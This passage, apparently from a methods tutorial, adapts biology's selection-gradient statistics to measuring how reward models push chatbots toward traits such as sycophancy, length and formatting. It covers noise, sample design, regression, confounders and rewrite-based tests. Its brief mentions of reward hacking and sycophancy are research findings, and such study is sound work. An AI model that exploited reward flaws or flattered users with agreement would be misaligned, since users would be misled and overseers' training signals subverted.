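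Many different rewards can also explain the same outputs. Joselowitz and colleagues obtained eight rewards that classified sentences about equally well, yet some mainly punished toxicity and others mainly rewarded its absence. *Learning from Failures* (2025) narrows the possibilities by focusing on comparisons where the reward model is wrong or uncertain. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) instead estimates a probability distribution over rewards, which shows how much uncertainty remains. *IR³* (2026) breaks the recovered reward into internal features to find those behind reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how that reward is computed.

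Hitchhiking can also mislead an auditor. An auditor who saw only how Soubki and colleagues' suggestion-following models answered wrong suggestions could easily infer that training had rewarded deference. Developers who have access to the reward can avoid this problem by using it to score responses.

### Noise in the scores

Suppose a judge's score is the true trait score plus a random error unrelated to the trait or the reward. The score's *reliability*, R, is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between responses. On average the error does not change the covariance with reward, but it does increase the variance of the trait scores. With a single trait, the regression coefficient is the covariance divided by that variance, so

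estimated coefficient = R × true coefficient

If the true coefficient is 0.40 and the reliability is 0.5, the estimate will be 0.20. This shrinkage, called *attenuation*, affects regression coefficients and therefore estimates of direct pressure. The noise that causes it does not bias total pressure, but mistakes in yes-or-no labels do. If a judge mislabels a random 10 per cent of agreeing replies and 10 per cent of correcting ones, the covariance shrinks by a fifth.

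With several traits, noise in one score can also inflate another trait's coefficient. In the earlier example, the reward depended only on warmth, but agreeing replies were warm more often. If 20 per cent of all replies agree and the warmth score has a reliability of 0.5, the regression gives warmth a coefficient of about 0.45 instead of 1, and agreement 0.27 instead of zero. A team could then penalise agreement because its warmth score was noisy.

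Biologists have the same problem. Dingemanse, Araya-Ajoy and Westneat (2021), in *Most Published Selection Gradients Are Underestimated*, reviewed ten years of standardised gradients in the journal *Evolution* and found that 59 per cent of 325 estimates relied on traits measured once. Most of the others averaged too few measurements to remove the bias. Behaviour can be especially hard to measure reliably. One study in the review measured insects' courtship signals once each, although the signals' repeatability (biologists' term for reliability) ranged from 0.06 to 0.32.

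Dingemanse and colleagues show that a standardised gradient shrinks only by a factor of the square root of R, so a true value of 0.40 becomes 0.28 when R is 0.5. Standardising expresses the coefficient per standard deviation of the observed scores, and noise increases that standard deviation, which offsets part of the shrinkage.

The remedy is to average repeated scores. If their errors are independent, averaging n scores raises the reliability from R to nR / (1 + (n − 1)R). Averaging four scores that each have a reliability of 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.8, which raises the estimate in the single-trait example from 0.20 to 0.32. Alternatively, the analyst can score each response twice, use the correlation between the two sets of scores to estimate R, and divide the single-score coefficient by that estimate. Dingemanse and colleagues got the most precise results from errors-in-variables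 models, which account for the noise within the regression.

For a chatbot, a repeated measurement means scoring the same response again. Sampling another response to the same prompt would mix real variation in the trait with errors in the score. A judge set to give the same answer every time will appear perfectly reliable even if its scores are wrong, so the repeats should use different judges or differently worded rubrics. Repetition doesn't remove biases that all the judges share. If the judges and the reward model all give long replies higher scores, the errors will correlate with reward, and the coefficient may be too large.

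The correlation of 0.497 between human and model scores gives a rough idea of how large attenuation could be. If the people and the judge measured the same thing, were equally reliable and made independent errors, each would have a reliability of about 0.5. If the people instead made no errors, the judge's reliability would be about 0.25.

### How many prompts and responses

*The strength of phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Kingsolver, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 63 field studies and found that most had samples of fewer than 135 individuals, and therefore low statistical power. Model responses are much easier to collect, but responses to the same prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. The analyst should compute a covariance for each prompt, average the covariances, and estimate the standard error of that average by dividing the standard deviation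 of the covariances by the square root of the number of prompts.

Suppose the chatbot accepts the user's mistake in 20 per cent of its replies to each prompt. Agreeing replies earn 0.5 more reward on average, but this gap has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. For any one prompt, rewards also have a standard deviation of 1 among agreeing replies and among correcting replies. The true covariance is 0.08, as in the previous section. The table shows the standard error for different ways of dividing 4,096 responses.

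| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 512 | 0.011 |
| 16 | 256 | 0.013 |
| 32 | 128 | 0.016 |

Precision changes little between two and eight responses per prompt. Above eight, it falls because more responses to the same prompts cannot average out differences between prompts. With 512 prompts and eight responses each, an estimate will usually fall between 0.06 and 0.10. With only 100 prompts, the range widens to roughly 0.03 to 0.13, which is enough to establish the direction of the pressure but not its size.

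For a real reward, the analyst can run a pilot with about 50 prompts and eight responses to each to estimate how much the covariances vary across prompts. If their standard deviation is 0.24, as it would be here, a standard error of 0.01 requires (0.24 / 0.01)², or nearly 600 prompts. Rare traits need far more. If the chatbot accepted a mistake once in a thousand replies, all 4,096 responses would contain about four examples, too few for a useful estimate however the analyst divided the responses among prompts.

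## Regressing reward on the traits

Once every response has a reward and trait scores, the analyst can compute each trait's total pressure, which is its covariance with reward, and its direct pressure, which is its coefficient in a regression of reward on all the traits.

### The procedure

1. Put the data in a table with one row per response, giving its prompt, its reward and its trait scores.
2. For each prompt, subtract the average reward from every reward and the average trait score from every trait score.
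3. Divide each centred trait by its standard deviation over the whole table, so that a coefficient gives the extra reward for one standard deviation more of the trait. Leave the reward in its own units, because β refers to those units.
4. Compute each trait's covariance with the centred reward.
5. Regress the centred reward on all the centred traits together by ordinary least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared prediction errors.
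6. Compute standard errors clustered by prompt.

Centring matters because the tilt acts on each prompt separately. If a developer added three points to the reward of every response to one prompt, no behaviour would change. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a shift does change the regression coefficients unless the analyst centres the data.

The distortion can be large enough to reverse a coefficient's sign. Suppose one standard deviation of extra length earns 0.4 points on every prompt. Half the prompts ask for a fact and half for an essay. Replies to the factual prompts average two standard deviations shorter and earn two points more. A regression with centring gives length the correct coefficient of 0.4, but one that pools all the responses without centring gives −0.3, because it mixes the reward for length with the difference between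 the two kinds of prompt.

Giving each prompt its own intercept in the regression has the same effect as centring. Either way, a prompt on which a trait never varies contributes nothing to that trait's coefficient. For example, if the chatbot accepts a particular mistake in all eight of its replies, we can't tell from those replies whether accepting it raises the reward.

Clustered standard errors allow for dependence between responses to the same prompt. With a single trait, each response contributes the product of its centred trait score and its residual, the part of the reward that the regression leaves unexplained. These products are summed within each prompt, and the standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared prompt totals, divided by the sum of the squared centred trait scores. Suppose the reward for length has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, and rewards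 scatter around each prompt's own line with a standard deviation of 1. With 512 prompts and eight responses to each, the clustered standard error is about 0.030. The ordinary formula gives 0.019, which is too small.

Resampling whole prompts has much the same effect. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses 1,000 such resamples for its estimates of how reward varies with length. It also tests the estimator on synthetic data with a true slope of 0.5 and gets 0.51. If human raters each rated several prompts, the analyst should cluster by rater instead.

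### From total pressure to direct pressure

Let S be the list of total pressures, and let P be the table of the traits' variances and their covariances with one another. The regression coefficients are then

g = P⁻¹S

where P⁻¹ is the matrix inverse of P. The formula follows from writing the centred reward as a weighted sum of the traits plus a residual:

r = g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + … + e

Least squares makes the residual e uncorrelated with every listed trait. Taking the covariance of both sides with trait k therefore gives

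S_k = P_k1·g₁ + P_k2·g₂ + …

A trait's total pressure is thus its own coefficient times its variance, plus every other trait's coefficient times the covariance between the two traits. In matrix form this is S = Pg, where S is the vector of total pressures, P is the traits' covariance matrix and g is the vector of coefficients. Multiplying S by P⁻¹ recovers g. Lande and Arnold's formula for selection gradients is the same, with relative fitness in place of reward.

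Suppose the analyst has standardised length and agreement, which correlate at 0.5, and that their covariances with reward are 0.40 and 0.20. For two standardised traits with correlation ρ, the formula reduces to

g₁ = (S₁ − ρS₂) / (1 − ρ²)

and the same expression with the subscripts exchanged. So

- length: (0.40 − 0.5 × 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.40
- agreement: (0.20 − 0.5 × 0.40) / 0.75 = 0

The reward increases with length but does not depend on agreement once length is in the regression. Even so, the linear forecast at β = 0.5 is that agreement will increase by 0.10 standard deviations and length by 0.20.

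These numbers fit the earlier example of the chatbot that accepts a user's mistake in 20 per cent of its replies. Agreement then has a standard deviation of 0.4, so a rise of 0.10 standard deviations is 4 percentage points, the same as the earlier forecast. Agreeing replies earned half a point more in that example, and in the regression, length accounts for the whole gap. Because agreement and length have a correlation of 0.5, agreeing replies are on average 1.25 standard deviations longer than the others, and at 0.40 points per standard deviation the extra length earns them 0.5 points.

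Soubki and colleagues built a case of this kind in which they could compute everything exactly. Their policy was a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible responses to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality score, and the trait correlated with quality but was not part of the reward. Under GRPO, the trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, even though the reward function stayed the same.

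### Leaving a trait out

If the analyst forgets to measure length, the regression has only agreement to work with, and its coefficient becomes 0.20. In general, when a trait is missing from the list,

coefficient of agreement = its coefficient with length included + (coefficient of length × slope of length on agreement)

Here that is 0 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20. This *omitted-trait bias* arises only if the missing trait affects reward and varies with a trait on the list.

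The bias can also hide a real reward. If the reward added 0.20 for agreement and subtracted 0.40 for length, a regression that left out length would give agreement a coefficient of zero. The total pressure on agreement would also be zero, so weak training would leave it about where it was. *In search of the best methods for multivariate selection analysis* (Morrissey, 2014) describes something similar in the wild Soay sheep of St Kilda. In years without a population crash, lambs with longer horns survived about as well as others. But longer-horned lambs tended to be heavier, which helped them survive. Once Morrissey included body mass and leg length in the regression, horn length had a negative coefficient.

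The regression coefficient describes what the reward tracks among the listed traits, and adding a trait to the list can change it. Total pressure is a covariance, which does not depend on which other traits are listed, so it remains the better guide to what training will do.

Wang and colleagues tried both approaches on their reward-model edits. Besides the covariance forecast, they made one from "prices", which they measured by deleting a feature such as headers from a response and recording how far the score fell. They multiplied the changes in these score drops by the covariances among the features, which gives the product Pg with score drops in place of regression coefficients. This forecast also got all 20 directions right, but it explained only 50 per cent of the standardised change, against 82 per cent for the covariance forecast. The researchers attribute the gap to length, which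 was not among the features they measured this way. The gap was smaller in a replication, where the price forecast explained 59 per cent and the covariance forecast 66 per cent.

Regression coefficients would not have lost anything in that way, at least on the sample used to estimate them. If g and S come from the same responses, multiplying g by P returns S exactly, because the coefficients of the listed traits already include the contribution of any omitted trait. This does no harm when the coefficients are used for forecasting, but it makes them risky to use for diagnosis.

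Even a regression on a complete list of traits would not establish cause. Suppose agreeing replies are longer because a chatbot that accepts 344 then works through the next step. Agreement would then raise the reward by making replies longer, and holding length fixed would hide this effect. To separate such cases, the analyst has to edit responses and see whether the reward changes, as the next section describes.

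### Pass-or-fail rewards and pairwise votes

The same procedure works when a program scores answers as 1 or 0, because such a reward still has covariances with the traits. Many analysts still prefer *logistic regression*, which models the log-odds of success as a weighted sum of the traits and so never predicts a probability below 0 or above 1. Its slopes are in log-odds, so the analyst has to convert them before comparing them with g.

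If a response has predicted probability p of passing, that probability changes with a trait at a rate equal to the logistic slope times p(1 − p). Biologists average this rate over all the individuals in the sample, then divide by the average success rate to express it in relative fitness, as Morrissey and Goudie (2022) describe in *Analytical results for directional and quadratic selection gradients*. When the traits are roughly normally distributed, the average before the division equals the ordinary regression coefficient.

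Suppose the logistic slope for length is 0.50. If every response has about an even chance of passing, the converted slope is 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125. If every response passes about 90 per cent of the time, the converted slope is 0.045. Whether to divide by the success rate depends on the training method. Filtered fine-tuning removes failures, so Price's formula divides by the share of responses that survive, which gives 0.25 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The forecast β·Cov(s, r) uses the reward without this division.

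A yes-or-no trait can't increase by a small amount, so the analyst compares predictions with the trait present and absent. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) does this for features of the responses a judge compares. It averages the change in predicted win probability when a feature's sign flips from negative to positive, holding the difference in length at its observed value.

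Logistic regression also works poorly with a separate intercept for each prompt. With only two responses per prompt, an ordinary fit estimates slopes at roughly twice their true values, even in a very large sample. Conditional logistic regression avoids this problem, but plain linear regression is usually simpler for a pass-or-fail reward.

Pairwise votes are more convenient. Developers commonly train a reward model so that the probability of preferring response A to response B is a logistic function of A's reward minus B's. A logistic regression of votes on the differences in traits between A and B therefore gives slopes in units of that reward. Because both responses answer the same prompt, taking differences also removes whatever the prompt adds to both rewards.

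### What published regressions found

An early application to sycophancy is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The team took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose between two chatbot responses. For each of 23 traits, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs, GPT-4 judged which response had more of it or whether the two were about equal. The team then predicted the human choices from these judgements, using a Bayesian logistic regression with a prior that pulled the coefficients towards zero.

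The 23 traits predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single trait changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive traits, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

Sharma and colleagues tested how much this result depended on their list of traits by leaving out one trait at a time and refitting the model. Matching the user's beliefs remained among the strongest predictors, although authoritativeness sometimes ranked higher. This gives some reassurance that unmeasured traits don't explain the result, though the test could only leave out traits they had measured. Their list included conciseness and thoroughness but not word count, so length could still explain part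 of the result.

The trait was also broad, since matching the user's beliefs includes agreeing with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined hh-rlhf, along with two other preference datasets, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the effect size varied between datasets, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This narrows the earlier finding considerably, because people's choices can reward agreement without rewarding agreement with mistakes.

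Sharma and colleagues' regression describes human choices, which a reward model may not reproduce faithfully. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) regressed the reward itself. It used 160,800 pairs from hh-rlhf, and GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text for 19 features. Two, helpfulness and harmlessness, were "target" features that the data was meant to teach. The other 17, including eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoiler" features that a reward model might pick up by accident. The regression included a separate intercept for each pair.

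The researchers ran the regression on a small open-source reward model before and after it was trained on hh-rlhf. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 points, while the one for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Both versions scored the same texts, so the change in coefficients reflects a change in the reward, not in the sample. Their scores also spanned similar ranges, roughly 14 to 15 points, so a change of scale is an unlikely explanation. Training seems to have taught the model most of what it was meant to, though the model still gave eloquence a sizeable bonus.

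The estimates depend on fewer comparisons than the dataset contains. In 73 per cent of the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo gave both texts the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, so at most about 43,000 pairs could contribute to the harmlessness coefficient. Revel and colleagues also found that some labels changed when a different model did the labelling.

More recent preference data shows how much the list of traits matters. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) fitted a regression to 137,113 votes across 116 models from Compar:IA, a French government platform where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The regression estimated a separate overall strength for each model, so that bold text would not look valuable just because a strong model used it often. The table shows how the odds of winning change with a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait.

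| Trait | Fitted alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The last column uses the 127,092 votes with complete measurements. On those votes, the figure for bold was 20.4 per cent when the regression included only formatting, so its fall to 11.0 per cent comes from the added traits, not the smaller sample. In an otherwise even contest, a response with 11 per cent higher odds wins 52.6 per cent of the time.

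The last column is not the only valid estimate. Zilinskas and colleagues caution that a longer answer may also be more complete, so controlling for length can remove some of what voters rightly valued. A team forecasting how much bold text a reward model trained on such votes would lead to should use the total, which includes the part of the effect shared with other traits.

### Curvature and combinations

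A linear regression gives each trait one slope, but the reward for a trait often levels off as the trait increases. Suppose the reward for length is 0.4z − 0.1z², where z is length in standard deviations from the average. The slope is 0.4 at average length, falls to zero at two standard deviations above it, and is negative beyond that. If lengths are normally distributed, the linear regression gives a slope of 0.4, the average over the sample. That is a fair guide to the first steps of training, but not once replies have become much longer.

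To detect curvature, the analyst adds the square of each trait to the regression. Biologists define the curvature coefficient as the average rate at which the slope changes, which is −0.2 here. As Morrissey and Goudie explain, the regression returns this number only if the analyst halves the squared scores before fitting. Otherwise it returns −0.1, which the analyst has to double. The analyst should square the original scores and subtract prompt averages afterwards, because squaring scores already centred by prompt would measure how unusual a length is for that prompt. Yes-or-no traits have no curvature. For length, many analysts take the logarithm, which builds in diminishing returns.

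One trait's effect on reward can also depend on another trait, which the analyst can test by adding the products of traits to the regression. Zilinskas and colleagues tried all ten pairwise products of their five formatting traits, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, deleting headers and bold text from a response lowered the reward by 0.174 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028, but deleting both lowered it by 0.485, or 2.4 times the sum. Each kind of formatting partly substituted for the other, so measuring either one alone understated the effect of formatting as a whole.

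### Near-duplicate traits

Suppose the analyst scores "agrees with the user" and "validates the user", the two scores correlate at 0.95, and their total pressures are 0.20 and 0.19. The formula gives coefficients of 0.20 for agreement and 0 for validation. If sampling error had moved each total by 0.01, to 0.19 and 0.20, the coefficients would have swapped. They sum to 0.20 in both cases, so the analyst can tell from the data that the pair is rewarded, but not which of the two traits is responsible.

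The *variance inflation factor* measures this problem. For each trait it equals 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of that trait's variance that the other listed traits can predict. The overlap multiplies the standard error by the square root of this factor. At a correlation of 0.5, as between length and agreement, the standard error grows by about 15 per cent. At 0.95 it more than triples. If one trait is an exact combination of others, P has no inverse and the coefficients are undefined.

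Revel and colleagues dropped every feature with a variance inflation factor above 5. This steadies the remaining coefficients but brings back omitted-trait bias, because they absorb the dropped feature's effect on reward. Sharma and colleagues scored agreement with the user's stated beliefs and agreement with the user's implied beliefs as separate traits. The errors in the two coefficients were correlated, so the team reported a combined effect. Combining is better when two scores mean nearly the same thing, but when they mean different things, as warmth and agreement do, the analyst should keep both and collect more responses that score high on one and low on the other.

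Traits from a sparse autoencoder need particular care because they can overlap. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports substantial overlap among the features its autoencoders learned, many of which had almost identical interpretations. An analyst who put them all into one regression could find that none of a behaviour's features has a significant coefficient, even though the behaviour earns a large reward in total.

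Morrissey met this problem with the Soay lambs. In years when the population crashed, survival clearly rose with body mass, leg length and horn length, but the regression could not reliably divide the effect among them, so selection was present even though the coefficients were not significant. Morrissey also shows that sampling errors exaggerate the overall strength of selection, measured as the length of the vector g. When the standard errors are as large as the coefficients, the exaggeration is about 40 per cent. The analyst should therefore not treat the sum of many uncertain coefficients as the strength of the reward's biases.

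### A coefficient belongs to a sample

Lamparth and colleagues stress that g depends on the reward, the list of traits and the distribution of responses. It would be the same on every sample only if the reward were an exact weighted sum of the listed traits, which it isn't if it is nonlinear in a trait or depends on traits left off the list. Suppose the next version of the chatbot agrees with mistakes as briefly as it corrects them. Length and agreement are then uncorrelated, and a regression that leaves out length gives agreement a coefficient of 0 instead of 0.20, even though the reward hasn't changed.

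*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated in late 2023, centring the features within each conversation and clustering the errors by participant. Among opening responses, which came from up to four models, one standard deviation of extra length went with 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale. In later turns, where people compared two responses from the same model, it went with 1.84 more points. Differences in overall quality between models probably don't explain the whole gap, because the regression already allowed for them. Comparisons within one model are closer to what reinforcement learning acts on, which suggests that coefficients from mixed collections of models may overstate the pressure for length in a single policy.

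A difference between samples may be due to chance. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports length coefficients of 0.169 and 0.394 from two stages of voting, but their 95 per cent intervals (−0.036 to 0.370 and 0.242 to 0.559) overlap. The analyst should test the difference itself before trying to explain it.

The traits that predict reward can change with the prompts. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) regressed training reward on a judge's harmfulness score and simple text features in several training environments. Outside the environment that asked for opinions on political questions, harmfulness alone did not account for the reward. Where users wanted open-ended advice, hedging and deflection had the strongest effects of the text features.

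The most awkward case is a bias that does not show up in the starting policy's responses. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* compares the reward model used in training with a "gold" reward from stronger judges. On responses from before reinforcement learning, the two rewards rose with the logarithm of length at almost the same rate, and for one reward model the slopes differed by 0.004. A length correction fitted to those responses would have been close to zero, so it could not have removed the length-related gap that opened between the two rewards during training.

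## Testing whether the trait itself earns the reward

A trait can have a large regression coefficient even if it has no effect on the reward. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which gloomy texts also contain more typing errors and sloppier formatting. If the reward model gives lower scores for errors and nobody has measured them, a regression will attribute the higher reward to cheerfulness. Statisticians call such an unmeasured quality a *confounder*, and the omitted-trait arithmetic in the previous section shows how it biases the coefficient.

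A longer list of traits helps only if it includes the right ones. Dobson, Pick and colleagues point out in *The use of multi-response models to improve inferences about natural selection* that the number of unknown confounders in wild populations is, in theory, unlimited. Reward models are easier to study in one respect, because they compute a score from the prompt and response alone, so every confounder is in text that an experimenter can edit.

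Dobson and colleagues also propose a partial check that needs no experiment. If a trait itself raises fitness, an extra unit of it should have the same effect wherever it comes from, so the slope between individuals should match the slope between years. For rewards, the analyst can compare the slope within one model's responses with the slope across several models. A large difference suggests that something besides the trait affects the reward, but matching slopes don't prove that the trait causes it, because a confounder can act at every level. The check also fails when success depends on how an individual compares with its close neighbours. Under GRPO, for example, the average score is the same on every prompt, so the slope between prompt averages is zero even if the trait earns reward.

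### What an intervention adds

Male long-tailed widowbirds have tails about half a metre long. If males with longer tails attract more mates, females may be choosing the tails. Or vigorous males might both grow longer tails and hold better territories, and females might be choosing the territories. These explanations are hard to tell apart by observation alone.

Andersson separated them by changing the tails. Stanford University's *Sexual Selection* describes how Andersson caught nine matched groups of four territorial males in Kenya and assigned the members of each group at random to four treatments:

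- cut the tail to about six inches
- glue on the removed feathers, making the tail about ten inches longer
- cut the tail and glue it back at nearly its old length
- put a ring on the leg and leave the tail alone

Andersson (1982), in *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, chose at random which males had their tails lengthened or shortened, so vigour and territory could not differ systematically between the treatments. The males had similar numbers of nests in their territories beforehand. Afterwards, those with lengthened tails gained the most new nests and those with shortened tails the fewest. Males with shortened tails held their territories as long as the others did, which counts against the idea that long tails help males compete with one another.

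The third treatment controls for any effect of cutting and gluing the feathers. Interviewed by Sridhar (2017) for *Revisiting Andersson 1982*, Andersson recalls planning to use only ringed birds as controls, then worrying that cutting and gluing might itself have an important effect. Testing a reward model with edited text raises the same concern, because the editing itself might affect the reward.

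Soubki and colleagues use the widowbird to introduce hitchhiking. They report that males with lengthened tails had higher mating success, but they also describe long tails as merely correlated with fitness, because an artificially longer tail "does not mean the bird will have more surviving descendants". In Andersson's experiment, tail length itself raised the number of nests, which was the measure of success, so the experiment does not support treating the tail as a hitchhiker. It did not establish whether the extra nests led to more surviving descendants, and Andersson notes that DNA tests of paternity did not yet exist. Similarly, showing that a trait raises a reward model's score does not show that it produces more of what the designers want.

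### Three ways to intervene on a reward

The most direct design changes one trait of a response and scores it again. Sometimes inserting a sentence is enough. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) puts "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of a response, so any difference in reward must come from those words. Most traits require a language model to rewrite the text, which may damage the response. *DynaCF* (2026) therefore discards rewrites that share too few words with the original, with stricter limits for mathematics and code. In such structured domains, it also requires the rewrite to keep every number. That filter would not work for the running example, because turning a reply that corrects 344 to 348 into one that accepts 344 removes a number.

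A second design uses pairs of responses built to differ in one trait. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models the same answer with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the answer was wrong, all five preferred the direct version. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong answer by an average of 22.6 per cent.

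The same researchers tested the effect of length by comparing a wrong answer with a concise correct answer and with a wordier version of that correct answer. The wordy versions averaged 477 words, and the concise ones 171. An older reward model favoured wordiness, while several newer ones penalised it, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. A length coefficient from one reward model may therefore have the wrong sign for another. However, only the wordy answers had been rewritten, so some of the difference could come from the rewriting.

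Constructed pairs can also supply combinations of traits that rarely occur naturally. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) explains that estimating the effect of length on a model's win rate requires both long and short responses from that model. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output built to be better was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of the original comparisons, so a regression had almost no data for separating the effects of length and quality. The researchers regenerated outputs to reverse the difference in length, but they caution that this may also have changed quality.

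Testing agreement with a mistake calls for a third design, in which the experimenter keeps the reply fixed and changes the prompt. A reply that accepts 344 is also wrong, so no edit to the reply can change agreement without changing correctness. But the answer "344" agrees with a user who suggested 344 and disagrees with one who suggested 356, and it is equally wrong in both cases. If the experimenter picks the suggestion at random, no other property of the question or the reply can vary systematically with agreement. Soubki and colleagues apply similar control to training in their experiment with suggestions of varying accuracy.

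Fein and colleagues took questions on which each reward model had ranked the correct answer first, then added correct and incorrect suggestions from the user. The models favoured the incorrect suggestion on 24 to 63 per cent of questions. The evidence of deference to the user is clearest for AllenAI's model, which favoured 99.6 per cent of correct suggestions and 58 per cent of incorrect ones. The older DeBERTa model favoured 63 per cent of incorrect suggestions but only 60 per cent of correct ones, although it had ranked all those correct answers first without a suggestion. Some of its changes may therefore reflect an unstable ranking more than deference. Comparing two different wrong suggestions would help to distinguish these explanations.

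### How RATE cancels the rewriter's side effects

Rewriting remains the most widely applicable design, and Reber and colleagues developed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) to deal with its main weakness. It works as follows:

1. Label each response according to whether it has the trait.
2. Have a language model rewrite the response to reverse the trait and change nothing else.
3. Have the model rewrite the result to reverse the trait again, so that it matches the original label.
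4. Score both rewrites with the reward model, and leave the original's reward out of the calculation.
5. Subtract the reward of the version without the trait from the reward of the version with it.
6. Average these differences over all the responses.

The second rewrite serves the same purpose as Andersson's cutting and gluing on every bird. If the rewriter always tidies the text, both rewrites are tidy, and the benefit of tidiness cancels when they are compared. Comparing the original with a single rewrite would leave that benefit in the estimate.

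Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a trait that should hardly matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors to the reviews that did. One such review had errors in 30 per cent of its words and scored −7.6. GPT-4o, the rewriter, corrected the errors while changing the opening to a consonant, and the score rose to −5.6. It stayed at −5.6 when a second rewrite restored the vowel. A clean review that began with a consonant scored −5.2, then −5.2 with a vowel, then −5.1 with a consonant again. For these two reviews, the estimated effect of starting with a vowel is:

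- −2.4 from the naive comparison of the originals, −7.6 − (−5.2)
- −1.0 with one rewrite, the average of −7.6 − (−5.6) and −5.2 − (−5.2)
- −0.05 with two rewrites, the average of −5.6 − (−5.6) and −5.2 − (−5.1)

Over the whole dataset, the first two estimates became more negative as the researchers added more errors, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

The correction can matter just as much for a trait of practical interest, such as length. The paper also lists rewards for eight randomly chosen answers to questions from an online forum. The naive estimate of the effect of being longer is 0.014, and the original answers' rewards range from about 0.08 to 0.14. The estimate is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Lengthening the four short answers raised their rewards by an average of 0.029, but shortening them again lowered the rewards by only 0.004, so most of the gain came from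 something other than the extra length, or from length that the second rewrite failed to remove. At least one of the twice-rewritten answers has a wordier opening than its original. Eight answers are too few to establish the size of the effect, but in larger samples, across several leading reward models, the naive method also gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness.

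Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two main assumptions. First, the rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Second, the reward must be the sum of two parts, one that depends on the side effects and one that depends on the trait and everything the rewriter leaves alone. The side-effect part then has the same average in both rewrites, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it on average.

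The first assumption could easily fail for agreement. The earlier reward model gives warm replies an extra point and ignores agreement. If the rewriter makes 80 per cent of its agreeing versions warm but only 30 per cent of its correcting ones, RATE will estimate an effect of 0.5 for agreement, when the true effect is zero. Scoring warmth in both versions would reveal the problem. Another check is to vary how often the trait occurs with another trait in the sample, since a sound estimate should stay the same.

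Some traits have no sensible opposite. When the researchers asked for a change of sentiment in a neutral question about folding clothes, the second rewrite was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". The rewriter also answered some questions instead of rewriting them, until the researchers told it not to. Reading a sample of rewrites catches such failures. The method is otherwise cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

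### What edited pairs show about reward models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied RATE's double rewrites to five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each trait and four reward models trained on the same public preference data. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The reward models preferred the version with lists 89.5 per cent of the time and the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time. People also liked lists, so these figures alone do not establish a fault. The models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 per cent of the formatting pairs, but on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

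The reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but disagreed with people on 40.6 per cent of pairs. Two judges choosing at random would disagree on 50 per cent. A model's overall preference rate can therefore be close to people's even when its choices on individual pairs match theirs only slightly more often than chance. Proprietary chatbots used as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 50 per cent for people.

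*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) handles side effects differently. It trains an encoder to represent traits such as length and confidence, with a separate term to capture changes that all the rewrites share. It then uses these representations to edit the reward model's final layer. Policies trained on an edited reward were less sycophantic and less needlessly verbose at similar judged quality, which suggests that the edits changed features the reward model was using.

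### Direct and total causal effects

Even a perfect experiment needs a decision about what else may change along with the trait. A more detailed reply usually takes more words, so detail may raise the reward both by itself and by adding length. In this path diagram, each number is the effect of one standard deviation of a trait, measured in standard deviations of length or in points of reward:

```
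detail ------------ 0.30 ------------> reward
   |                                     ^
   +--- 0.50 ---> length --- 0.20 -------+
```

The *direct causal effect* of detail is 0.30, the gain in reward from adding detail at a fixed length. The *total causal effect* also includes the path through length, which contributes 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, for a total of 0.40. Regressing reward on both detail and length gives detail a coefficient of 0.30, so controlling for length omits a quarter of detail's total effect.

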